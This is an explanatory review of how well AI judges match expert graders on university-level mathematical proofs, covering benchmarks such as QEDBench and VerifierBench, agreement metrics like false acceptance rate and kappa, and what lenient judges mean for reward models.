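# The gap between AI judges and human experts in grading advanced mathematical proofs, and its effect on reward models and benchmarks

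## What does it take to grade a proof, by person or by machine?

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from stated assumptions and reaches a conclusion through steps that must each follow from what came before. Mathematicians write most proofs in a mix of ordinary language and symbols, and they leave out whatever they expect the reader to fill in. Grading a proof means deciding whether the argument establishes the conclusion. Language models now write proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade them too. A model used this way, called an AI judge, receives a proof and returns a grade or a verdict. Researchers compare its output with expert grades, the scores that mathematically trained people give to the same proofs. The difference between the two is called the alignment gap.

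An exercise from an analysis course shows what a grader has to look for. The task is to prove that if continuous functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … on the interval from 0 to 1 converge uniformly to a function f, then their integrals converge to the integral of f. Suppose someone argues that at every point x the values fₙ(x) approach f(x), so for large n the two differ by less than any small number ε, and therefore the integrals differ by less than ε.

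The conclusion is true and each sentence sounds right, but the proof never uses the word "uniformly", which means that one n works for all points at once. The argument uses only convergence at each point separately, so how large n must be may depend on the point. Under that weaker assumption the claim is false. For example, a triangular spike of height 2n over the interval from 0 to 1/n has area 1 for every n, yet its value at any fixed point is 0 once n is large enough. A grader has to notice the omission and then decide whether the writer forgot to mention the assumption or did not see that it mattered.

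### Why a matching final answer is not enough

Much of the progress of language models in mathematics came from problems with a short final answer, which a simple program can compare with the known one. But a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many problems ask for a derivation and have no final answer to compare. For these reasons, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained an AI judge instead in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

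*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) gives a competition problem of each kind. The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problem has no final answer to match. It asks for a proof that for all large odd n, the digits of nᵏ, written in base 2n, exceed a fixed number d. The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n. The only such pair is a = b = 1, which anyone can guess by trying small numbers, but the guess is worth very little without the proof.

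Some models reach right answers through wrong proofs much more often than others. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had human judges read solutions to problems from a final-answer benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by about 8% when the proof also had to be correct, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%. Both models are old, but the comparison shows that a ranking by final answers may not reflect a large difference in the quality of reasoning.

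Formal proof checkers such as Lean escape the difficulty for proofs in their own programming-like language. Ordinary written proofs still need a reader.

### Problems at university level

The proofs in question range from late undergraduate to early graduate level. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers ten subjects at this level: analysis, complex analysis, abstract algebra, discrete mathematics, probability, ordinary differential equations, number theory, combinatorics, algorithms and graph theory. Typical sources are textbook exercises and doctoral qualifying examinations. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both, but excludes true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions because a model can guess the answers.

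Even within a single subject, graduate proofs have to be graded differently from introductory questions. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), a graph theory benchmark, uses exact match to check introductory questions on definitions and counting. Its graduate proofs required human experts alongside an AI judge, because several approaches may be valid and a proof may be partly right.

Olympiad problems are hard because they demand ingenuity with mostly elementary tools, and they come with official solutions and an established scale, usually 0 to 7 points. University problems rely on a body of theory, so graders must decide what the writer may take for granted. One qualifying-exam problem from Kong and colleagues requires finding two functions with prescribed poles on a smooth complex curve of genus one, then proving that the curve is isomorphic to a smooth cubic in the plane. A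 writer who may cite the Riemann–Roch theorem can finish the first part in a few lines, but doing it without the theorem takes real work. Whether the short version deserves full marks depends on the course, and two competent graders could disagree about it even if both read the proof correctly.

Graders have little to rely on when they assess solutions to research problems, because often no reference proof exists and only a few specialists can follow the argument. In the expert evaluation for *RMA* (2026), a system for research mathematics, at least three specialists judged each problem and could answer "correct", "inconclusive" or "incorrect". For one set of problems, a solution counted as correct only if all of them agreed. University-level proofs fall in between. The result is known and a correct proof is usually in print, but nobody has decided in advance how many points to deduct for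 a given gap.

### What a judge receives and what it returns

An AI judge always receives the problem and the proof. It may also receive a reference solution (a known correct proof) and a rubric (written instructions on which features of a proof earn which score). Competition graders call the rubric a marking scheme. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the full setting when the judge has all of this material, and the blind setting when it has only the problem and the proof. A blind judge must in effect solve the problem itself before it can tell whether something is missing. Ma and colleagues also tested the two settings in between, with only the reference solution or only the marking scheme.

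A marking scheme can be detailed. One example from Ma and colleagues is for a USAMO problem in which students must prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, and 2 for the lemma that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots. It also sets ceilings, such as a maximum of 5 of the 7 points for a proof with a flawed lemma.

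Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these grading schemes from the reference solutions, and experts found about 85% of them reasonable. The human graders were told to treat the scheme as a guide and to give full credit to valid proofs that took a different approach. An AI judge with the same scheme has to use the same discretion, which is harder than checking whether a proof contains each listed step.

A grader can give a pass or fail, a score, or a report on errors. Shao and colleagues' judge first lists the issues it finds, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Researchers turn a score into a verdict by choosing a pass threshold. QEDBench scores proofs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1 and passes those that get at least 0.9. This threshold separates proofs with an oversight from proofs with an isolated logical error,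 and the flawed proof about integrals could pass or fail.

Error reports are more informative than scores but harder to produce. Kong and colleagues asked their experts to separate fatal errors, which destroy the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. The experts also had to read each proof to the end, because the first error is often trivial and the one that matters comes later. Such annotations also allow meta-verification, which means checking whether the errors a judge reports are real and justify its grade. This check is useful because a judge may correctly reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues gave credit only for verdicts with sound reasons, the share of flawed proofs that the models correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points on average.

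### A benchmark score or a training reward

Benchmarks average grades over many problems to measure how well a model, called the solver, writes proofs. In reinforcement learning, the grade is the reward. The solver writes proofs, a judge scores them, and training adjusts the solver to make high-scoring proofs more likely. A judge used this way, as Shao and colleagues used theirs, is called a reward model.

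A benchmark needs accurate average grades, and a judge's errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. But when grades are used as rewards, each proof's grade affects training. If the judge gives full marks to a proof with a gap, training pushes the solver towards that kind of proof, however accurate the average grade is.

### Measuring agreement on pass or fail

Take 100 invented proofs. Experts pass 60 of them and fail 40, and an AI judge grades the same proofs.

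| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Experts fail | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of the proofs experts fail that the judge passes, here 16 of 40, or 0.4. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of the proofs experts pass that the judge fails, here 6 of 60, or 0.1. Neither rate is a share of all 100 proofs.

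Papers on proof grading don't all use "false positive" and "false negative" in the same way. Most researchers in this field, including Shao and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and Gonzalez and colleagues, call it a false positive when a judge accepts a flawed proof. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, call this a false negative and use "false positive" for a correct proof that the judge rejected. A reader who compares false negative rates across papers may therefore mistake a lenient judge for a harsh one. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

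The judge agrees with the experts on 54 + 24 = 78 proofs, so its plain accuracy is 0.78. Plain accuracy can overstate how well a judge grades, because a judge that passed every proof would score 0.6 on this set and 0.9 on a set where experts pass nine proofs in ten.

Balanced accuracy corrects for the mix of good and flawed proofs by averaging the rates of correct verdicts on each, 1 − r for good proofs and 1 − a for flawed ones. Here it is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. A judge that passes every proof gets 0.5 on any mix.

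Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two rates, or twice their product divided by their sum. In the example it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72. Both *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) and Kong and colleagues use it. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate, so a judge that accepts most bad proofs scores low even if it accepts every good one, and a judge that accepts every proof scores 0.

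*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) instead reports precision, the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed. In the example, precision is 54 out of 70, or about 0.77. Precision depends heavily on the mix of good and flawed proofs. If experts passed only 10 of the 100, a judge with the same a and r would pass 9 good proofs and 36 flawed ones, and its precision would drop to 0.2.

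Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The judge passes 70% of the proofs and the experts pass 60%. If the judge assigned its passes at random, the two would still agree on about 54% of the proofs (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With an observed agreement of 0.78, that is (0.78 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.52. A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa treats the two graders alike, so it also suits comparisons between humans. Nader and colleagues report it for pairs of human graders.

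None of these figures shows whether a judge would give the same verdict again. Naik and colleagues measure this as self-consistency, the share of proofs on which three runs with the same prompt agree. Self-consistency doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that passes every proof is perfectly consistent.

### Measuring agreement on scores

Where grades have more than two levels, researchers usually report a correlation and a mean absolute error. Pearson's correlation, written r in most papers (not to be confused with the false rejection rate), is 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the experts' scores, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when the judge's scores fall in a straight line as the experts' scores rise. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two scores. Bias is the average of the judge's score minus the expert's, so a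 positive value means that the judge gives higher scores than the experts on average.

A paper that reports only one of correlation, mean absolute error and bias may leave out the error that matters. Suppose experts give three proofs 1, 3 and 5 points out of 7, and the judge gives them 3, 5 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the mean absolute error and the bias are both 2 points, and a proof that deserved 5 gets full marks. If experts instead give two proofs 2 and 6 points and the judge gives them 6 and 2, the bias is 0, although the judge is off by 4 points each time and reverses their order.

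Ospanov and colleagues rely mainly on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for graded scales. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so one disagreement of three points counts as much as nine disagreements of one point.

### How the judge's pass rate depends on its errors

Benchmarks often publish only the share of proofs that a judge passed. Simple counting connects that share to the experts' pass rate. Let experts pass a share q of the proofs. The judge passes a fraction 1 − r of these, which contributes q(1 − r) to its total. Experts fail the remaining share 1 − q, and the judge passes a fraction a of those, which contributes (1 − q)a. The judge's pass rate is therefore

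q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a.

With the table's numbers, this gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, as expected. The identity is much older than AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship", and statisticians use it to correct estimates from imperfect screening tests.

Subtracting the true rate q from the judge's pass rate leaves (1 − q)a − qr, which is the share of all proofs the judge wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. These shares cancel when q = a/(a + r). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, where they cancel at q = 0.75. The judge overstates the true rate when q is below 0.75 and understates it when q is above 0.75. If 750 of 1,000 proofs are correct, the judge would wrongly accept 75 and wrongly reject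 75, so it would still report the correct total of 750.

A much worse judge can also match the experts' pass rate. Suppose experts pass 50 of 100 proofs, and the judge passes 30 of those 50 and 20 of the other 50. Both pass rates are 50%, but the judge and the experts disagree on 40 proofs. Grading by coin flip would produce about 50 disagreements. Kappa is 0.2, and the judge's grades would be close to noise if used as a reward. A pass rate close to that of the experts is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell good proofs from bad ones.

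The identity is exact for the proofs on which researchers measured a and r. Applying it to other proofs with the same two values assumes the rates stay the same, which is risky when the new proofs come from a stronger solver whose mistakes are harder to see.

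## How far do AI judges and experts disagree on university-level proofs?

In QEDBench, released in February 2026 and later presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Gonzalez and colleagues had seven AI judges and a team of human experts grade the same university-level proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and every judge passed more. Every judge also passed at least 38% of the proofs that the experts failed.

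### The problems, the solvers and the experts

QEDBench has 272 proof problems. Gonzalez and colleagues reworded each one by hand to make it harder for a model to recall a memorised solution. They then used o3-deep-research, a web-searching model, to look for published solutions. Of the 214 problems they could confidently classify, the search found solutions for 88 and none for 126. Experts passed 70.4% of the proofs for problems with a solution online and 69.3% for those where the search found none. The solvers therefore seem to have gained little from solutions that were easy to find, although a failed search doesn't prove that a solution was missing from their training data.

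Five solvers attempted every problem and produced more than 1,300 proofs. Experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, 76.8% of GPT-5 Pro's, 66.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 64.0% of o3-deep-research's and 45.2% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's.

A solver had up to 2,000 seconds per attempt and scored 0 if it still returned nothing after three retries. Counting these empty answers lowers the solvers' results for reasons that have little to do with mathematics, and it makes the judges look better because rejecting an empty answer takes no skill. GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of the error messages from these attempts 0.25 or 0.5 for restating the problem, but neither score is a pass, so both count as correct rejections. If a tenth of the proofs that experts failed were empty, for example, an overall false acceptance rate of 38% would mean a rate of about 42% on the rest.

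All 48 graders had taken doctoral-level courses, and some held doctorates in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Each graded problems in the fields they published in. They gave a score, wrote a justification and marked where the errors were. The work took more than 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof if one person read each.

### The rubrics and the judges' instructions

Each problem has two rubrics, both with the same six scores from 0 to 1. The expert rubric allows proofs to use standard graduate theorems and skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course rubric imitates university course marking, so it penalises the use of advanced theorems without deriving them. The experts used only the expert rubric, while the AI judges graded every proof once with each rubric.

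One combinatorics problem shows how much a grading rubric must specify. A descent in a permutation is a place where a number is followed by a smaller one, and E(n, k) is the number of permutations of 1 to n with exactly k descents. The task is to prove that the alternating sum E(n, 0) − E(n, 1) + E(n, 2) − … equals the number of alternating permutations, whose entries alternately rise and fall.

Taken literally, the claim is false. For n = 2, the permutations are 12, with no descent, and 21, with one. The sum is 1 − 1 = 0, but 12 is an alternating permutation. For n = 3, the sum is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, but there are two alternating permutations that start with a rise. Under both rubrics, the solver should therefore notice that the sum is zero for even n. The course rubric isn't stricter on every point, because it is more lenient about the sign for odd n. A proof with the wrong sign because of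 an algebraic slip gets 0.75 under the expert rubric, which is a fail, but a proof with a wrong sign can still get 0.9 under the course rubric, which is a pass.

GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and experts revised them until the rubrics matched the experts' own standards. Both AI models also served as judges, alongside Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have superseded all seven judges and all five solvers.

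Gonzalez and colleagues told each judge to act as a strict academic evaluator and grade only by the rubric. The prompt included the rubric and the proof, but had no separate field for the problem or a reference solution. The judge had to return only a score. They then used a second prompt to ask for an explanation of that score.

### Pass rates and error rates

The table gives the results under the expert rubric. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of each judge's passes that the experts had failed.

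| Judge | Pass rate | Same verdict as experts | False acceptance (a) | False rejection (r) | Passes that experts failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3% | 82.7% | 43.0% | 5.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 82.0% | 45.7% | 5.0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 81.8% | 38.0% | 8.8% | 17% |
| Grok 4 | 75.4% | 80.9% | 41.4% | 8.7% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 78.9% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% |
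| Qwen 2.5 Max | 85.7% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 27% |

A judge that passed every proof would agree with the experts on 67.7% of them. Llama 4 Maverick's agreement rate is less than 7 percentage points higher. It almost never rejects a good proof, but it accepts three in four flawed ones.

DeepSeek-V3 has the pass rate closest to the experts', and Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as the best aligned on that measure. Yet four of the other six judges agree with the experts more often. The identity for the pass rate explains why. With q = 0.677, a = 0.396 and r = 0.123, it gives

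0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.594 + 0.128 = 0.722,

which is exactly the published 72.2%. In a set of 1,000 proofs with the same rates, DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly accept about 128 and wrongly reject about 83. Because these errors partly offset each other, its pass count would be only 45 too high, but it would give the wrong verdict on 211 proofs.

Experts failed about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed, and more than one in four of those that Llama 4 Maverick passed. Someone who reads only the proofs a judge has passed would find about the same share to be flawed, provided that the solvers produce a similar mix of good and flawed proofs.

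The experts gave failing grades to about 440 proofs, so a false acceptance rate near 40% has a sampling error of roughly 5 percentage points either way. The difference between GPT-5.2 Pro (38.0%) and DeepSeek-V3 (39.6%) is therefore too small to rank one ahead of the other. The gap between either of them and Llama 4 Maverick is far too large to be due to chance.

Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that drafting the rubrics may have given GPT-5.2 Pro an advantage as a judge, but the results don't clearly show one. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the table, is 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.56 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in the rubrics.

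The order of scoring and explaining may matter more. Models that reason internally before they answer can check a proof even if they are allowed to output only a number. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick are ordinary chat models that do their working in the text they write, so here they had to score a graduate-level proof without working through it first. These three agreed least with the experts. They may be weaker models, or they may have done better if they had listed the errors first, as the judge in *DeepSeekMath-V2* does. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A judge's written comments also provide little evidence of how it chose a score, since it wrote them afterwards.

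### Stronger solvers and harder mistakes

The false acceptance rates in the table are averages over five solvers of very different quality. About a third of the flawed proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the weakest. Pass rates for each solver show that the judges did much worse on proofs from some of the others.

Experts passed 76.8% of GPT-5 Pro's proofs and failed 23.2%, while GPT-5.2 Pro, as a judge, passed 89.3%. Even if GPT-5.2 Pro passed every proof that the experts passed, the other 12.5% of proofs must be ones that they failed. It therefore passed at least 12.5/23.2, or 54%, of GPT-5 Pro's flawed proofs, compared with 38% of flawed proofs overall. The same calculation gives at least 52% for DeepSeek-V3 and at least 72% for Llama 4 Maverick. All seven judges passed at least half of GPT-5 Pro's flawed proofs.

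These are lower bounds, because for every good proof a judge rejected, it must have accepted one more flawed proof. Judges favoring a solver from their own company can't fully explain the result, since judges from the other companies were just as generous. The calculation doesn't show why GPT-5 Pro's mistakes were so hard to catch, but applying the 38% figure to its proofs would have considerably underestimated the problem.

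### Differences in the scores

Scores differed more often than verdicts. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the same score as the experts to 47.5% of the proofs, a higher one to 30.9% and a lower one to 21.6%. It reached the same verdict as the experts on 81.8%, so about a third of the proofs got the same verdict but a different score. Llama 4 Maverick scored 42.5% of the proofs higher than the experts did and only 8.7% lower.

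The average error was modest. The experts' mean score was 0.795, compared with 0.830 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.901 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The pass threshold is 0.9, so a judge that gives 0.9 to a proof the experts scored 0.75 counts as wrongly accepting it, just as if it had passed a fabricated proof. Gonzalez and colleagues report that further analyses of the pass-or-fail decisions ruled out the coarse scale as a simple explanation for the gap. Still, the false acceptance rate alone doesn't show how serious the missed errors were.

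### Which subjects show the largest gap?

The abstract of the February paper reports score inflation of up to +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, +0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, +0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and +0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Each figure is the judge's largest difference from the experts in any subject, and all four come from combinatorics. Averaged over all proofs, the same judges' scores were only 0.06, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.11 higher than the experts'.

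Combinatorics is also one of the smallest subjects in the benchmark. Its published pass rates are all multiples of one eleventh, which implies eleven problems and at most 55 proofs. Complex analysis, where Grok 4 scored 0.15 below the experts, the lowest value of any judge, has only six problems.

The table compares GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick with the experts in each subject. The number of problems and the experts' pass rates were calculated from the published results for each solver. Differences in pass rate are in percentage points.

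| Subject | Problems | Experts' pass rate | GPT-5.2 Pro: score | GPT-5.2 Pro: pass rate | Llama 4 Maverick: score | Llama 4 Maverick: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 49 | 62% | −0.03 | −7 | +0.03 | +16 |
| Abstract algebra | 41 | 69% | +0.06 | +20 | +0.13 | +30 |
| Analysis | 41 | 75% | +0.06 | +14 | +0.11 | +21 |
| Discrete mathematics | 36 | 57% | +0.08 | +6 | +0.23 | +36 |
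| Number theory | 25 | 69% | +0.03 | +6 | +0.12 | +26 |
| Differential equations | 24 | 93% | −0.02 | −3 | +0.02 | +3 |
| Probability | 20 | 84% | +0.02 | +5 | +0.08 | +14 |
| Graph theory | 19 | 42% | +0.03 | +1 | +0.16 | +37 |
| Combinatorics | 11 | 44% | +0.10 | −2 | +0.36 | +47 |
| Complex analysis | 6 | 83% | −0.14 | −29 | +0.03 | +12 |

A judge's scores can be too high without its pass rate being too high. In combinatorics, GPT-5.2 Pro scored proofs 0.10 too high on average but passed slightly fewer of them than the experts did. The excess came mostly from partial credit for proofs that it still failed. In abstract algebra, its scores were only 0.06 too high, but its pass rate was 20 percentage points above the experts', evidently because many proofs were close to the threshold, where a small difference in score changes the verdict. All five judges with the lowest pass rates had their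 largest excess of passes in abstract algebra.

Gonzalez and colleagues see a divide between discrete subjects, where judges are lenient, and continuous ones, where they tend to be harsh. Such a divide fits the solvers' results fairly well, since experts passed 93% of the proofs on differential equations but fewer than half of those in combinatorics and graph theory. It fits the judges less well. All seven were lenient in analysis, a continuous subject, where they passed 8 to 21 percentage points more proofs than the experts. In algorithms, a discrete subject, five gave lower scores than the experts.

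In the continuous subjects, AI judges grade harshly mostly in complex analysis. The proposed explanation is that experts let a proof skip routine steps in a contour integral, while AI judges deduct points when they are omitted. This is plausible, but one unusual problem out of the six could account for much of the difference.

### Do judges ignore the rubric?

Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether more specific instructions bring a judge closer to the experts by comparing GPT-5.2 Pro's scores under each of the two rubrics with the experts' scores. With the expert rubric, Pearson's correlation was 0.69 and the mean absolute error was 0.13. With the course rubric, the figures were 0.67 and 0.14. The researchers call this "rubric insensitivity". In their view, the model's internal standard for a good proof overrides the instructions, so better grading will have to come from training rather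 than more detailed prompts.

The experts did not grade by the course rubric. Suppose a proof correctly applies the residue theorem, a standard tool for computing integrals, without deriving it. An expert following the expert rubric gives it 1, but a judge following the course rubric might give it 0.5. The judge's error would then be 0.5 instead of 0, even though it followed its instructions.

Following the course rubric would therefore move a judge's grades away from the experts', lowering the correlation and raising the error. Both changes occurred, but they were slight. A judge that ignored the new rubric would show almost no change, but so would one that followed it if few proofs used advanced theorems, so we can't distinguish these cases from the two correlations alone.

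The judges' own grades are a better test, and they did change under the course rubric. All seven judges accepted fewer of the proofs that the experts had failed and rejected more of those that the experts had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, and its false rejection rate rose from 8.8% to 11.0%. DeepSeek-V3's false rejection rate rose from 12.3% to 16.1%, which Gonzalez and colleagues take as a sign that it applied the rule against advanced theorems. Llama 4 Maverick's false rejection rate rose least, from 2.5% to 3.4%, and it still accepted 72.1% of the flawed proofs.

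The changes also varied by subject. In complex analysis, where a single powerful theorem can prove most of a result, the judges' average scores fell by 0.06 to 0.13. In graph theory, no judge's average moved by more than 0.03. The sample for complex analysis is small, but the difference is consistent with judges following the rule where it applies.

Gonzalez and colleagues could reply that they saw experts often take off 0.5 to 0.75 for unproved advanced theorems, even though the expert rubric didn't ask them to. If experts did this regularly, the course rubric should have brought the judges' grades closer to theirs, and the fact that it didn't would be evidence for insensitivity.

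However, their examples don't establish that. In one number theory problem, two solvers assumed the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. The experts gave the proofs 0.25 and 0.5, and one commented that the assumption made the question pointless. In an algorithms problem, solvers assumed that a graph was finite, although the claim also covered infinite graphs. Under either rubric, an expert would object to a proof that assumes what it was meant to avoid or covers only some of the cases.

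To settle the question, experts would also have to grade a sample of the proofs by the course rubric. The experiment shows that this change of instructions didn't close the gap, but other changes might. The conference abstract by Gonzalez and colleagues lists underspecified prompts among the explanations their analyses ruled out, but comparing two rubrics isn't enough to rule that explanation out.

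### How reliable are the experts' grades?

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, calls QEDBench "genuinely careful" but argues that formal checking will soon make this kind of grading unnecessary. However, some of the experts' published comments don't match their scores.

One discrete mathematics problem asks for a symmetric Venn diagram of n congruent convex polygons. A theorem from 1975 rules this out for six or more sets. The expert who graded Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempt called it wrong and had found a result showing that the construction is impossible, but still gave it 0.75, the score for a nearly correct proof with one isolated mistake. Gemini 3.0 Pro's attempt got 0.5 because the problem was so hard, although the expert wrote that it shouldn't count as a proof. Neither score is a pass, so they don't change the error rates, but they do affect the averages and correlations.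 To match the experts here, the judges would have had to grade too generously.

Some of the problems are flawed. One in abstract algebra asks for a proof of a false statement. The experts gave 0 to solutions that claimed to prove it, while nearly every judge gave 0.9. The experts were right, but a case like this tests whether a judge checks the problem itself as well as whether it can follow a proof. Gonzalez and colleagues also note that a fixed set of expert grades may undervalue valid proofs that use an unusual approach.

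The paper's charts label the experts' grades "human consensus", but neither the main text nor the appendices on judge reliability report how often two experts gave the same proof the same score. Without that figure, it is hard to know how closely even a perfect judge would match the experts' grades.

Expert errors can inflate a judge's measured false acceptance rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that the experts reached the wrong verdict on a random 10% of the proofs. For them to pass 67.7%, about 72% of the proofs would have to be correct. The experts would wrongly fail a tenth of these, or 7.2% of all proofs. Since they failed 32.3% in total, about 22% of the proofs they failed would be correct. A judge that never made a mistake would accept all of those and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 22%. Expert error on that scale could explain much of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% rate, but not most of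 Llama 4 Maverick's 74.8%.

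## Do newer and stronger models grade proofs better?

All the judges QEDBench tested have since been superseded, so their error rates may not describe current models. On the same proofs, some newer judges make fewer errors, but others still pass most flawed proofs. The best evidence at university level comes from VerifierBench, the grading half of AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues released in July 2026.

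### How VerifierBench works

VerifierBench contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam problems. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof and marked the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it.

One of the proofs is meant to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a fixed area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that a shortest curve would need constant curvature and so would be a circle, then concludes that the circle is shortest. The expert marked this last step as fatal because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step mixes up two sign conventions for curvature, a recoverable error.

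A proof counts as valid only if it has neither kind of error. If a judge passes a proof with one harmless slip, that counts as a false acceptance, but QEDBench's experts could give such a proof 0.9, which is a pass.

The experts also saw AI-written assessments of each proof. Kong and colleagues told them not to trust these by default, but the assessments may still have swayed some experts and made the AI judges look more accurate than they are.

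### Verdicts and reasons

The judges received the problem and the proof, without a rubric or reference solution, and had to write an assessment and list the errors. The table gives percentages averaged over four attempts. The last two columns use meta-verification, so those scores also depend on the judge's reasons.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Credit on flawed proofs, with reasons | Balanced F1, with reasons |
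|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 78.4 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
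| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted more valid proofs than GPT-5.2 and rejected more flawed ones. A change in strictness alone would not explain both improvements. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from "high" to "xhigh" increased its score for writing undergraduate-level proofs by 11 points but left its balanced F1 for grading at 76.0.

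Claude Opus 4.8 passed 62% of the flawed proofs, more than any other judge. At the rates in the table, it would pass 79% of the proofs in a set where half were valid. GPT-5.5-xhigh would pass 53%, close to the correct 50%, but would still misjudge about a quarter of the proofs.

Scores drop when the judge's reasons count, because a second model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the judge's report with the expert's notes and deducts credit for missed or invented errors. In the circle example, a judge would get full credit for finding both errors, 0.75 for finding only the missing existence argument, 0.5 for criticizing only the sign convention, and 0 for accepting the proof. Experts agreed with the second model's assessments 96.7% of the time.

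The credit column is therefore an average, and it is still generous because a rejection for the wrong reason earns half marks. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs and earned 55.1 points out of 100, or about 0.75 of full credit per correct rejection. The published averages are consistent with two explanations: the model may have found the fatal error nearly every time but missed smaller ones, or half its reports may have been perfect and the other half poor.

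Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.92 per correct rejection, the highest of any judge. At most about 15% of its correct rejections were poorly supported. This may be because it rejected only proofs with obvious errors, which are the easiest to explain.

### Why these rates don't carry over to other proofs

Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge. They had Intern-S2-Preview, a fairly small open model, check each candidate several times. They dropped proofs with an obvious verdict and kept plausible ones on which the model's verdicts varied.

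This selection raises error rates. Suppose a judge sees 100 flawed proofs, 60 with blatant errors and 40 with subtle ones. If it rejects all 60 and accepts half of the 40, its false acceptance rate is 20% overall but 50% on the proofs with subtle errors. Selecting proofs on which Intern-S2-Preview's own grades were uncertain may also put that model at a particular disadvantage.

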